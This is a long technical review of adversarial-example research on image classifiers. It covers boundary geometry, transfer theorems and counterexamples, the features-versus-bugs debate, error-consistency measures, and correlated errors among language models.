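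However, the distances include only crossings within the valid pixel range, and on the ordinary MNIST network, 90% of directions in a subspace of only six dimensions had none. The samples include negative weights, so many of them point away from the perturbations that the search found. The near boundary may therefore cover only the part of each subspace where most weights are positive, instead of surrounding the image, though that part could still be large and continuous.

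### Where the boundary bends

Direct measurements of curvature suggest that the fifty directions are not just a result of an imprecise search. The curvature of a boundary along a direction is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best there. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 input values, so the boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, along directions at right angles to one another. Paiton and colleagues count curvature as positive where the boundary bends around the image and negative where it bends away. At the point nearest to the image, a positive curvature can't be larger than 1 divided by the distance to the image, because a boundary that bent more tightly around the image would come closer to it somewhere else.

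Curvature depends on second derivatives, which are zero or undefined for ReLU networks, so Paiton and colleagues used networks with a smooth activation function instead. They used the first ten directions for each of 50 images. Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures, and the curvatures were notably larger in the subspaces found by the search than in random ones. This explains how the √(n/k) rule can be accurate in random subspaces even though the boundary bends strongly in others.

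The boundary's mean curvature was higher at the end of an adversarial perturbation than on the path between two test images. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter in both places. The difference between adversarial and ordinary training was smaller in random subspaces, so an experiment limited to random directions could miss much of the flattening.

For ordinary networks, the mean curvature near images tended to be negative, which agrees with *Classification regions of deep neural networks*. That paper also reports that different images share the curved directions. According to *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017), shared directions with positive curvature let one very small perturbation change the labels of most natural images. If the boundary bends around many images in the same direction, a step in that direction will cross it for all of them. These directions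 are shared between images in one network, though, and the boundaries of two separately trained networks need not bend in the same directions.

Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier formulas for curvature were wrong, and test them on spheres of radius r, where every principal curvature should be 1/r. For a 2016 formula by Poole and colleagues, the average error in Paiton's table is exactly 1/(nr) for every sphere, where n is the number of dimensions. This is the error expected if the formula gives all n − 1 curvatures correctly and adds one zero, for the direction perpendicular to the surface. With 3,072 dimensions, an extra zero makes almost no difference. A later formula by Moosavi-Dezfooli had smaller errors on spheres of radius 0.1, but much larger ones at radius 1 and 10. The main difference is that it does not scale the gradient to length 1, which may be a mistake only in the printed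 version. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier studies may have computed correct values, and their own results mostly agree with those studies.

### Distances in hundreds of random directions

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, measured boundary distances along random orthogonal directions, without searching for directions with a nearby boundary. On MNIST, they used 784 directions, one per input dimension, and moved both ways along each. On CIFAR-10, they used 1,000 directions. Each step outwards had an l2 length of about 0.56 on MNIST and 0.43 on CIFAR-10. For most of Paiton and colleagues' images on the ordinary network, the boundary was less than 0.43 away in all of the first ten directions, closer than a single CIFAR-10 step.

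He and colleagues compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained network on each dataset. In random directions, the adversarially trained network's boundary was farther away on CIFAR-10 but closer on MNIST. Yet the shortest perturbations they found on MNIST were 20% longer for the adversarially trained network, so its boundary had moved away in the worst direction. If both networks had flat boundaries, the distances in random directions would grow in proportion to the shortest distance. Either adversarial training also changed the shape of the MNIST boundary, or the measurement along random directions is misleading.

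The second possibility is plausible because Paiton and colleagues report that this experiment also clipped the pixels. On an image with only black and white pixels, each pixel can move in only one direction, so clipping removes about half of a random perturbation's entries and leaves only those that move pixels towards grey. Two clipped random directions then have an expected cosine of about 1/π = 0.32, or an angle of 71°, instead of being orthogonal. As with the random directions in the 2017 distance measurement, the results would partly reflect how well each network classifies images with lower contrast. CIFAR-10 images have fewer pixels at the limits of the pixel range, so clipping should affect them less.

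Even so, the distances help distinguish adversarial images from ordinary ones. Many adversarial examples lie just across a boundary, so random steps from them often return to the original class. He and colleagues trained a small network to detect adversarial images from their boundary distances and the classes beyond the boundaries. On images of digits, it was at least 90.4% accurate against an attack designed to resist small random changes. The network receives the distances sorted by size, so it can't tell which direction each one belongs to.

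### Equal distances, different boundaries

Sorting the distances would matter for comparing two networks, although it does not matter for recognizing adversarial images. Suppose two networks have flat, perpendicular boundaries at the same distance from an image. Distances measured along random directions then have the same distribution for both networks. But the shortest perturbation that crosses one boundary runs parallel to the other, so it never reaches the second boundary.

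Paiton and colleagues' search could also give two networks identical lists of fifty distances for an image even though their fifty directions have almost nothing in common. In 3,072 dimensions, projecting a direction from one 50-dimensional subspace onto an unrelated subspace of the same size leaves only about 0.13 of its length.

An average margin is even less informative about where a boundary lies, since two networks with the same average could have boundaries in different places. The margin also changes during training. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) tracked the distance from images to the nearest boundary on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. The distance jumped after the first pass through the data and then declined, even late in training when accuracy barely changed. Adversarial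 training largely prevented the decline. So two networks can have similar accuracy but different margins simply because one trained for longer.

Most of these studies compare such statistics, and only the 2017 count tries one network's directions on another:

| Study | What it compares between networks | Does it compare locations? |
|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | Whether steps in the source's directions also fool the target | Yes, but only at one step length |
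| Fawzi and colleagues | How well each network's distances fit the √(n/k) rule | No |
| He and colleagues | Minimum and median distances over random directions | No |
| Mickisch and colleagues | Average distances to the nearest boundary | No |
| Paiton and colleagues | Distances, curvatures and neighbouring classes | No |

As a control, Paiton and colleagues repeated the search on a second architecture, WideResNet-70-16. With ordinary training, its distances to the boundary differed little from those of ResNet-50, but with adversarial training they were larger. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture did, although the curvature check on the second architecture covered only ten images, with eight directions per image.

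They also trained digit networks from five different starting points for each training method, but trained each CIFAR-10 network from only one. The distance to the boundary varied less across the five networks for a given image than across images for a given network. This matches Katzir and Elovici's finding that the chance of transfer depends mostly on the image. It is also stronger evidence than equal averages, because it suggests that an image close to one network's boundary is close to the others' too. But each network's shortest perturbation could still point in a different direction.

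Paiton and colleagues could test this on their existing digit networks by following the directions found on one network until the other four change their labels. They could also measure how much the networks' subspaces overlap. If the first ten directions of two digit networks were unrelated, a direction from one subspace would have on average 1.3% of its squared length in the other.

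## Threes and sevens: a proof that perturbations transfer and a dataset where they do not

The distances so far come from particular trained models, so they can't show whether accurate but fragile models must have nearby boundaries or merely happened to have them. Tramèr and colleagues considered the hypothesis that if two models have low error on a task and small perturbations fool each of them, then perturbations computed on one also fool the other. If this were true, a model could resist transferred perturbations only if it also resisted perturbations computed on itself. They proved a version of it for simple classifiers and then built a dataset on which the hypothesis fails.

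### Moving a digit towards the other class

The proof concerns a perturbation that uses no model at all. For a task with two classes, such as telling 7s (y = +1) from 3s (y = −1), average the images of each class and take half the difference:

δ = ½ (mean of class +1 − mean of class −1)

The perturbation moves an image by a step of length ε along δ, against its own class:

r = −ε · y · δ/‖δ‖

A 7 becomes slightly more like the average 3, and a 3 slightly more like the average 7.

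Tramèr and colleagues write the classifier as f(x) = w · φ(x) + b, where the sign of f gives the class and φ turns the image into a list of features. For a linear model, φ(x) is the image itself. For a quadratic model, φ(x) also includes the products of pairs of pixels. In a neural network, φ is everything before the last layer. The vector δ_φ is half the difference between the class means of these features. The alignment Δ is the cosine of the angle between w and δ_φ.

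The shift also has to survive the trip through φ. Tramèr and colleagues split the change in the features into a part along δ_φ and a perpendicular part:

φ(x + r) − φ(x) = α · δ_φ + β · δ_φ^⊥

Here δ_φ^⊥ is perpendicular to δ_φ and has the same length. Theorem 2 in the preprint states that if Δ is much larger than the classifier's error rate and

mean of (−yα) ≥ 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) · mean of |β|

then the shift fools the classifier with non-zero probability.

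To see why, call y · f(x) the lead of an image, which is positive if the classifier is right. If both classes are equally common, b cancels and the average lead is w · δ_φ. If β is zero, the shift changes each lead by yα(w · δ_φ), so the average lead drops to zero when −yα averages 1. Some leads must then be zero or negative, and since the classifier made few errors before, the shift must have caused some of them. If β is not zero, the perpendicular part might raise the lead, so α has to be large enough to offset the largest possible increase.

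The preprint underestimates that worst case by using 1 − Δ. If w has a cosine of Δ with δ_φ, its cosine with a direction perpendicular to δ_φ can be as large as √(1 − Δ²), by Pythagoras's theorem. The preprint's theorem still holds with this larger value, but its condition becomes stricter. At Δ = 0.51, the factor in front of |β| rises from 0.96 to 1.69.

### Four classifiers on shifted digits

Tramèr and colleagues shifted 3s and 7s from MNIST by a distance of 4. The digits stayed easy to read, though some showed a faint trace of the other digit.

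| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy on shifted digits | Alignment Δ | Meets the published condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

The theorem does not cover the convolutional network, even though that network has the highest alignment. Its layers do not preserve the direction of the shift well enough, so too little of the shift ends up along the difference between the class means in feature space. The network still mislabelled 24% of the shifted digits, which doesn't contradict the theorem because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

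For the linear model, β is zero, so the error in the proof makes no difference. The preprint does not give α and β for the other models, so the quadratic model and the fully connected network may not meet the corrected condition, but the shift clearly fools them.

Every linear or quadratic model without positive alignment had low accuracy on this task. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that perturbations will transfer between any accurate linear model and any accurate quadratic one. This conclusion goes a little beyond the theorem, because positive alignment alone does not guarantee transfer. At Δ = 0.1, the factor in front of |β| would be about 10.

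The theorem also does not establish the hypothesis for the usual attack, which follows the gradient of a source model. It shows that one direction, the class-mean shift, fools several models, but the linear model's gradient points along w, which is 57° away from that shift. On these digits, gradient steps of length 4 did transfer between the linear and quadratic models, at a rate above 60%.

The shift also works on other tasks. For all ten digits, Tramèr and colleagues changed each pixel by 0.3 according to the sign of the difference between the means of the image's class and a chosen target class. Accuracy fell to between 2% for the linear model and 66% for the convolutional one, though this step can be twice as long as the earlier one. On the DREBIN malware data, they changed fewer than 10 of the 1,000 features on average, and accuracy fell from over 94% to 65% for the linear model and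 72% for the network. The average malware app is probably not a possible program, so the direction between the class means can fool a model without meaning much to a person.

### Two pixels that separate the boundaries

For the counterexample, Tramèr and colleagues allowed pixel values to be negative and added a pattern to two pixels in the centre of each digit. The two pixels have the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. This is an XOR pattern, so neither pixel predicts the class alone, but their product predicts it perfectly.

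Suppose the two pixels, p and q, are always 1 or −1. The 7s have (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and the 3s have (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both pairs average to (0, 0). A linear model's score at the average of two points is the average of its scores at those points. If it separated the classes by these pixels alone, its score at (0, 0) would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible, so it has to rely on the strokes. The quadratic model can use the product pq, which is 1 for 7s and −1 for 3s.

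Let s summarize the strokes, with s = 1 for a typical 7 and s = −1 for a typical 3. Suppose the linear model's score is s, the quadratic model's score is s + 5pq, and a positive score means 7. The table starts from a 7 with p = q = 1.

| Change to the 7 | Linear model | Quadratic model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, a 7 | 6, a 7 |
| Strokes moved to s = −1 | −1, a 3 | 4, a 7 |
| Sign of q flipped | 1, a 7 | −4, a 3 |
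| Signs of p and q both flipped | 1, a 7 | 6, a 7 |
| Strokes moved and sign of q flipped | −1, a 3 | −6, a 3 |

Each model has a boundary close to this image, but in a different direction. Along s, the linear model's boundary is at distance 1 and the quadratic model's is at distance 6. Along q, the quadratic model's boundary is at distance 1.2, and the linear model's label never changes. The distance between the boundaries is therefore 5 along s and undefined along q, although both models are accurate and fragile.

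Tramèr and colleagues found the same on the altered digits. Gradient steps fooled the linear model and sign changes in the centre fooled the quadratic one, but neither perturbation fooled the other model. Fooling both required combining the two. The preprint describes the sign change as flipping the signs of both pixels, but that leaves their product unchanged, so presumably they flipped only one. In the example above, a plain gradient step would fail on the quadratic model because it lowers p and q equally. Their product falls to zero and then rises again, so the score never drops below about 0.8.

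The class-mean shift fails here too. If both sign patterns are equally common in each class, each of the two pixels has the same mean in 3s as in 7s, so the shift does not change them. But the quadratic model has their product as a feature, with a mean of 1 for 7s and −1 for 3s. Much of δ_φ lies along this feature, which the shift does not change, so α is small.

The dataset disproves the hypothesis as a general claim, because two models can be accurate and fragile without having boundaries that are close together. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether natural datasets behave this way. The example also depends on a model that cannot represent the pattern. Two neural networks could both learn it, and flipping one pixel might then fool both.

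### Directions that provably fool many classifiers

In *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2019) derived shared directions from the training data alone. For a training set that a flat boundary can separate, let w* be the unit normal of the separating boundary that stays farthest from the nearest examples. They proved that moving any training example far enough along w*, toward the other class, changes its label under every linear classifier that labels the whole set correctly.

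The proof is short. A standard result gives w* as a weighted sum of the training examples,

w* = Σ λᵢyᵢxᵢ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢyᵢ = 0

If another linear classifier, with unit normal w and offset b, labels every example correctly, then yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) > 0 for every i. Multiplying each inequality by λᵢ and summing cancels b and gives w · w* > 0. The two normals are therefore less than 90° apart, so a long enough step along w* also crosses the other classifier's boundary.

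The required step length depends on the classifier. If its nearest training example is at distance γ from its boundary, and the best possible distance is γ*, the cosine between w and w* is at least γ/γ*. A classifier with half the best distance is therefore within 60° of w*, and a step along w* needs to be at most twice as long as the shortest step that crosses the boundary. As γ shrinks, the guarantee disappears. Charles and colleagues remark that a single step length works for all separating classifiers and all training examples, but this does not follow from their theorem.

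They also extended the result to two classifiers trained on independent samples of n examples each. They assume that the weight vectors have length at most B and the inputs length at most R, that the two training procedures are independent, and that each classifier gives all but a fraction ρ of its own examples a correct score of at least 1. With probability at least 1 − 4/n², a single direction then works for both classifiers on at least

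(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

examples from each sample. For n = 10,000 and ρ = 5%, this is about 7,786 − 200BR, so the guarantee is empty if BR is above 39.

The proof for neural networks requires stronger assumptions. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units and no negative weights in the final layer, and they predict class +1 when the output exceeds a threshold. The region of class −1 is then convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A convex region is bounded by flat walls, and a training example of class +1 lies beyond at least one of them. The direction from a training example of class −1 to the class +1 example leads towards that wall, so following it far enough takes any point of class −1 out of the region. The same direction works for all such networks that label the training set correctly.

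The theorem implies little about small perturbations, because the direction runs from one real example to another of the opposite class and the step can be any length. It also fails for the XOR pattern, where neither class's region is convex. Moving from (1, 1) toward (1, −1) eventually changes the label, but moving the same way from (−1, −1) never does.

The direction for ReLU networks also works for linear classifiers, but w* does not always work for ReLU networks. The example Charles and colleagues give of this is faulty because its network mislabels two of the three training points, but a different network gives a correct example. Suppose (−1, 1) and (1, 1) belong to class +1 and (0, −1) belongs to class −1, so that w* points straight up. A network that assigns class −1 to the vertical strip between −½ and ½ and class +1 to everything else labels all three points correctly. Moving (0,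 −1) straight up keeps it inside the strip, so its label never changes.

Their experiment on MNIST shows a similar asymmetry. They trained 50 networks and 50 support vector machines, each on 10,000 randomly chosen images. Perturbations computed on networks often fooled other networks, and less often fooled support vector machines. Perturbations computed on support vector machines fooled networks only slightly more often than random perturbations did. This fits the 2017 measurement, where the gaps were much larger when the support vector machine was the source.

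### Fragile patterns that models share

These proofs do not explain why large networks trained on photographs would share directions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for the cause in the data in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function that assigns a number to an image, and call it useful if the number correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is non-robust if a small perturbation can reverse the correlation. Training encourages networks to use every useful feature, so separately trained networks probably learn many of the same non-robust ones. A perturbation that changes a shared feature moves an image towards the boundaries of all the networks that rely on it.

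To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a network assigned it a different class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. They trained a new network on it and tested that network on ordinary, correctly labelled images, where guessing would give 10% accuracy. With randomly chosen target classes, the network's accuracy was 63.3%. When each class had a fixed target class, accuracy was 43.7%, even though a network that relied on the visible content of the training images would choose the wrong class. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also help to classify ordinary images.

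The evidence on transfer is weaker. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images perturbed with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's perturbations. Shared features would explain this, but so would any other similarity to the ResNet-50 that both helps an architecture learn from these images and makes it easier to fool.

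Some of the accuracy has other sources. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributes at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy when the targets are random to faint traces of robust features. This objection is weaker when the targets are fixed, because the robust features then favour the wrong class. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn to classify correctly even from unaltered images that are all mislabelled, and treats the relabelling experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors.

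### Perturbations that fool only one network

The main reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), constructs perturbations that do not transfer. At each step, the attack pushes one ResNet-18 towards a chosen wrong class while pushing ten other ResNet-18s towards the correct one. With changes of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, it fooled the first network in 98.6% of cases. A newly trained network not used in the attack predicted the chosen class in only 0.8% of cases. For a standard attack, the two rates were 99.6% and 52.1%.

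Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed target classes. A network trained on the new perturbations classified only 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.7% for standard perturbations. It had learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels. These perturbations therefore contain almost nothing that helps classify ordinary images.

So one network can have a boundary crossing very close to an image where other networks trained in the same way have none. The hole in VGG-16's map of the anemone fish photograph was one such crossing. Ilyas and colleagues accept the result, since they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They add that it strengthens the evidence linking shared features to transfer, because the perturbations that were useless for training a new network also failed to fool one.

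*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, which reproduced both experiments, adds that whether a perturbation transfers depends on its size. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and gave the perturbed images to four more networks that differed only in their starting weights. They counted a perturbation as specific to the attacked network if it changed the other four networks' average output by less than a tenth of the typical difference between images of the two classes. Of the successful perturbations, 39.6% were specific at a limit of 3 brightness levels, 14.5% at 5 and 0.2% at 8. These results fit the idea, also suggested by the ImageNet networks' gradients, that the networks' boundaries follow a shared course but differ in their small wrinkles.

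Their definition includes lack of transfer, so they also needed independent evidence that the two kinds of perturbation differ. They applied the random crops, rotations and colour changes that the network had seen in training. Images with standard perturbations kept the chosen label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of those with deliberately non-transferable perturbations returned to their original class. Sharpness-aware minimization, which also made ResNet-18's boundaries more reproducible in Somepalli and colleagues' experiments, cut the share of specific perturbations at a limit of 3 from 39.6% to 16.2%. The average shortest step that changed the shared features stayed at 0.38, so the method seems to smooth out irregularities specific to one network without much moving the part of the boundary that networks share.

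### Other explanations from 2025 and 2026

Recent work suggests that networks could share weaknesses even without learning the same fragile patterns. A network often has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the concepts' directions overlap, which is called superposition. Changing one concept's direction then disturbs others, which need not be fragile themselves. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that this interference is enough to make small synthetic models vulnerable, and that models trained on similar data develop similar overlaps, which would explain transfer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), changing superposition in toy models changed their robustness, and changing robustness also changed superposition. The experimenters could not control superposition in a ResNet-18,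 so for that network they tested only whether robustness affects it.

The features that networks share may also be easy to see. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks transfer widely, and attributes this to the networks relying on whole objects instead of local textures or backgrounds. This fits the results in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, where a simple attack transferred between adversarially trained classifiers about as well as the strongest specialized one. Adversarial training is supposed to discourage fragile features, so fragile features alone can't explain this transfer.

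Two models can also share more than training data. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared detectors with the same or different underlying networks, pretraining and training data. Sharing the underlying network affected transfer more for one attack, while sharing the pretraining and training data affected it more for another. The study did not measure gradients or representations, but its results suggest that how alike two detectors appear depends on the attack used to compare them.

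## Whether nearby boundaries explain shared mistakes

Separately trained networks often misclassify the same unaltered test images. This seems to be because their boundaries nearly coincide. With two classes, two models disagree exactly on the inputs that lie between their boundaries. If little of the data lies there, the models give almost every input the same label, so on almost every input they are either both right or both wrong.

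Two very accurate models agree on almost every input because both are nearly always right, even if their few mistakes fall on entirely different inputs. To tell whether their mistakes coincide, one has to compare how often the models agree with how often they would agree based on their accuracies alone.

### Error consistency on a line

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, make this comparison with error consistency, which they adapted from Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between people who rate the same items. Two models agree on an input if both label it correctly or both label it wrongly. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are independent, the expected agreement is

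p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and error consistency is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the models err on exactly the same inputs, 0 if their mistakes overlap as much as chance would produce, and negative if they overlap less.

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the correct label changes at 0.50. A model with its boundary at 0.60 mislabels everything between 0.50 and 0.60, so it is 90% accurate. A model with its boundary at 0.62 is 88% accurate. The two models disagree only between 0.60 and 0.62, so their observed agreement is 0.98. Their expected agreement is 0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.804, which gives a kappa of 0.176/0.196 = 0.90. No pair with these accuracies could have a higher kappa, because models whose error rates differ by two points must disagree on at least 2% of inputs.

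If the boundaries are at 0.60 and 0.40 instead, both models are 90% accurate, but one errs only above 0.50 and the other only below. The observed agreement is 0.80, the expected agreement is 0.82, and kappa is −0.11. These boundaries are farther apart, which may seem to be the reason, but moving them closer together around 0.50 doesn't create any shared mistakes:

| Boundaries | Gap | Distances from an input at 0.10 | Inputs that both models mislabel | Kappa |
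|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.50 and 0.52 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.39 and 0.41 | none | −0.01 |
| 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 and 0.50 | none | −0.11 |

Two models make the same mistakes only where both boundaries lie on the same side of the true one. If the closer boundary is off by a share a of the inputs and the other by a + g, where g is the gap between them, both models err on a share a and only one errs on a share g. Shared mistakes therefore outnumber unshared ones only if both boundaries are off in the same direction by more than the gap. For small values, kappa is about 2a/(2a + g), or two thirds when a equals g.

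The usual baseline, the distance from the data to the boundary, does not test whether nearby boundaries explain shared mistakes. An input at 0.10 is 0.30 from the boundary at 0.40 and 0.50 from the boundary at 0.60. The boundaries are only 0.20 apart, which is less than either distance, so this pair would pass the 2017 test of closeness even though the two models never make a mistake on the same input.

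Kappa can also be written in terms of the error rates e₁ and e₂ and the share D of inputs on which exactly one model is right:

κ = 1 − D / (e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁e₂)

Kappa can therefore be estimated from figures that Somepalli and colleagues published for other purposes. Two of their ResNet-18s gave different labels to 4.04% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and networks of this kind misclassified 4.70% of the images. If both figures describe the same networks, kappa was at least 0.55, and each network shared at least 57% of its mistakes with the other.

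Nobody can draw the true boundary for photographs, because people's labels show only which side of it individual images lie on. When two networks make the same mistake on an image, that image is by definition on the wrong side of both their boundaries, but this doesn't explain why both boundaries are off in the same direction there. They may be off in opposite directions near other images, and kappa averages over all the images.

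### Photographs that many networks get wrong

Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet with human observers, who sorted the same images into sixteen categories. Three of the four image sets were altered: line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. On all three, the networks' mistakes were more consistent with one another than people's were. The most consistent pair was ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 (kappa = 0.793), although DenseNet-121 has far more layers and connects them differently.

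Networks and people shared few mistakes. On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the average kappa was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between ResNet-50 and a person. If some of these pictures were just hard to recognize, people should have failed on the same ones as the networks. The test counts the shape as the correct answer, so networks that rely on texture would all make mistakes in the same direction that people who rely on shape would not. A shared reliance on texture could therefore explain why the networks' boundaries are off in the same direction, which the closeness of the boundaries can't explain by itself.

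Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, used unaltered ImageNet photographs. They trained a ResNet-18 and then other networks, usually changing one thing at a time, such as the starting weights, the optimizer, the order of the images or the architecture. Kappa was about 0.7 in every case. At the networks' average accuracy of 69%, exactly one of two networks is therefore right on about 13% of the images, and both are wrong on about 25%. So many images lie between the two networks' boundaries, but about twice as many lie on the wrong side of both. For comparison, a single network changed its decision on an average of 12.4% of the images from one pass through the training data to the next.

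Changing the architecture to DenseNet-121 lowered kappa no more than small random differences in the hardware's calculations did. Somepalli and colleagues, who measured label agreement between images, and Hwang and colleagues, who measured how well attacks transfer, found that architecture mattered much more than starting weights. The comparison with the kappa result is loose because DenseNet and ResNet are both convolutional. Still, it suggests that two pairs of networks can share mistakes on natural images to the same degree even if the boundaries elsewhere differ more in one pair than in the other.

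Thirteen of the networks were all correct on 48.2% of the images and all wrong on 14.3%. If every image were equally difficult and the networks erred independently, all thirteen would be correct on about 0.8% of the images and all wrong on almost none. The pattern was similar for eleven much more varied models, including a vision transformer, an adversarially trained network and one trained on images with captions. At least ten of the eleven were correct on 46.0% of the images (the "trivial" ones), and at least ten were wrong on 11.5% (the "impossible" ones).

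When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images, kappa fell sharply, often to near zero. They infer that some networks have learned independent decision boundaries. But removing every image on which all the models agree would lower kappa for any set of models. With three models, the only images left would be those on which one model differs from the other two. The average pair would agree on exactly a third of these, however similar the models are. With eleven or thirteen models the effect is weaker, but it still lowers kappa. A kappa near zero on the remaining images is therefore not good evidence of independent boundaries.

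Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, found that the overlap exists throughout training. They trained 27 ResNet-50s on ImageNet and recorded, after each pass through the data, the share of networks that labelled each image correctly. For most images this share was near 0 or near 1, whereas independent networks would have produced shares close to the average accuracy. As training went on, images moved from the group near 0 to the group near 1, so the networks learned the images in much the same order. More powerful architectures first learned the images that weaker ones had learned, and then learned others.

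This suggests how boundaries could end up displaced in the same direction. If two boundaries both start at 0.80 in the example above and move towards 0.50, both models will mislabel the inputs that neither boundary has passed yet. Two networks that stop at similar accuracies would then share most of their mistakes because neither has learned the images that are learned later. If so, kappa should fall as the boundaries get close to the true boundary, unless the gap between them shrinks just as fast.

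### Wrong labels, hard images and shared training data

Wrong labels can produce shared mistakes even when the boundaries are almost perfect. Suppose the boundaries are at 0.49 and 0.51, where the models had no mistakes in common, and 5% of the test labels, chosen at random, are wrong. Both models now count as wrong on nearly all of the mislabeled inputs. Each has an error rate of 5.9%, and they still disagree on 2% of inputs. Kappa rises from −0.01 to 0.82, although neither boundary has moved.

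Meding and colleagues cite earlier research that found wrong labels on about 6% of the ImageNet validation images. They conclude that these errors contribute only slightly to the shared mistakes, but their own data suggest a larger role. For an experiment with human observers, they drew 100 trivial, 100 impossible and 100 intermediate images, removed those with known label errors, and equalized the groups at 57 images each. If they did this by cutting the larger groups to the size of the smallest, 43 images in one group, most likely the impossible one, had known label errors. The other 57 did not, so wrong labels can't explain all the shared mistakes.

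Some of the remaining images are ambiguous or unusual. ImageNet gives each photograph a single label, even if it shows several kinds of object. The networks' mean accuracy was 64% on images in which the observers saw a clear main category and 37% on images without one. Their accuracy was 61% when the object was presented normally and 34% when it was presented very oddly. In a separate experiment, people shown one trivial and one impossible image picked the one that was easier for a network 81% of the time. People can therefore recognize what makes an image hard for networks, even though they share few of the networks' mistakes on altered pictures.

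Difficulty is an alternative to the boundary explanation when it is measured independently of the networks' mistakes, for example by the number of objects in a photograph. If a difficult image just means one that most networks get wrong, difficulty only restates what needs explaining. Meding and colleagues built a dataset in which they controlled difficulty. The images were pure noise, and the classes differed only in how widely the pixel values varied. The greater the variation, the more similar neighbouring classes were, and the less accurately the networks told them apart. Networks made highly consistent mistakes on these images too. When classes overlap like this, even the best possible classifier gets some inputs wrong, and good models will share many of those mistakes.

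Difficulty also depends on the learner. Hacohen and colleagues report that AdaBoost, which combines many simple linear classifiers, learned images in an order that correlated little with the networks' order. The correlation should have been high if every method learned typical images before unusual ones. They also built artificial datasets on which networks of the same architecture learned in different orders. When they shuffled the labels at random, the networks memorized the images in different orders too. The common order therefore depends on how networks learn the structure of natural data.

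Networks can share mistakes without having seen the same training images. The two networks that Meding and colleagues trained on separate halves of ImageNet had about the same kappa as the others. Hacohen and colleagues split training sets at random and trained a group of networks on each part. The orders in which the groups learned the examples in a common test set were almost perfectly correlated. But random halves of a dataset come from the same sources and contain the same kinds of labelling mistakes and misleading patterns, such as the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues studied. These experiments rule out individual training images as the cause of most shared mistakes, but the way people collected and labelled the dataset could still be a cause.

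### Correlated errors in language models

Researchers have recently studied the same problem in language models. If the models fail on the same questions, a system in which one model checks another, or several vote, will miss many errors.

Kappa counts two wrong answers as agreement even if they differ. Two models that fail on the same tenth of the questions have a kappa of 1 even if they never give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. For 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. For 349 models on a harder set of 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

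Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options attracted three quarters of all wrong answers, models that chose independently would still agree 59% of the time. The figures also don't measure how often the models fail on the same questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports both kinds of result for 15 models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, yet a majority vote was only 84.3% accurate, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

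Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question draws models to the same wrong answer. Models still shared wrong answers more often than expected. On a scale like kappa's, the excess averaged about 0.17 for pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.09 for pairs whose writing differed most. They measured similarity by how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's. Their baseline accounts for tempting wrong options, but it uses each model's overall error rate, so some of the excess could come from questions that are hard for every model.

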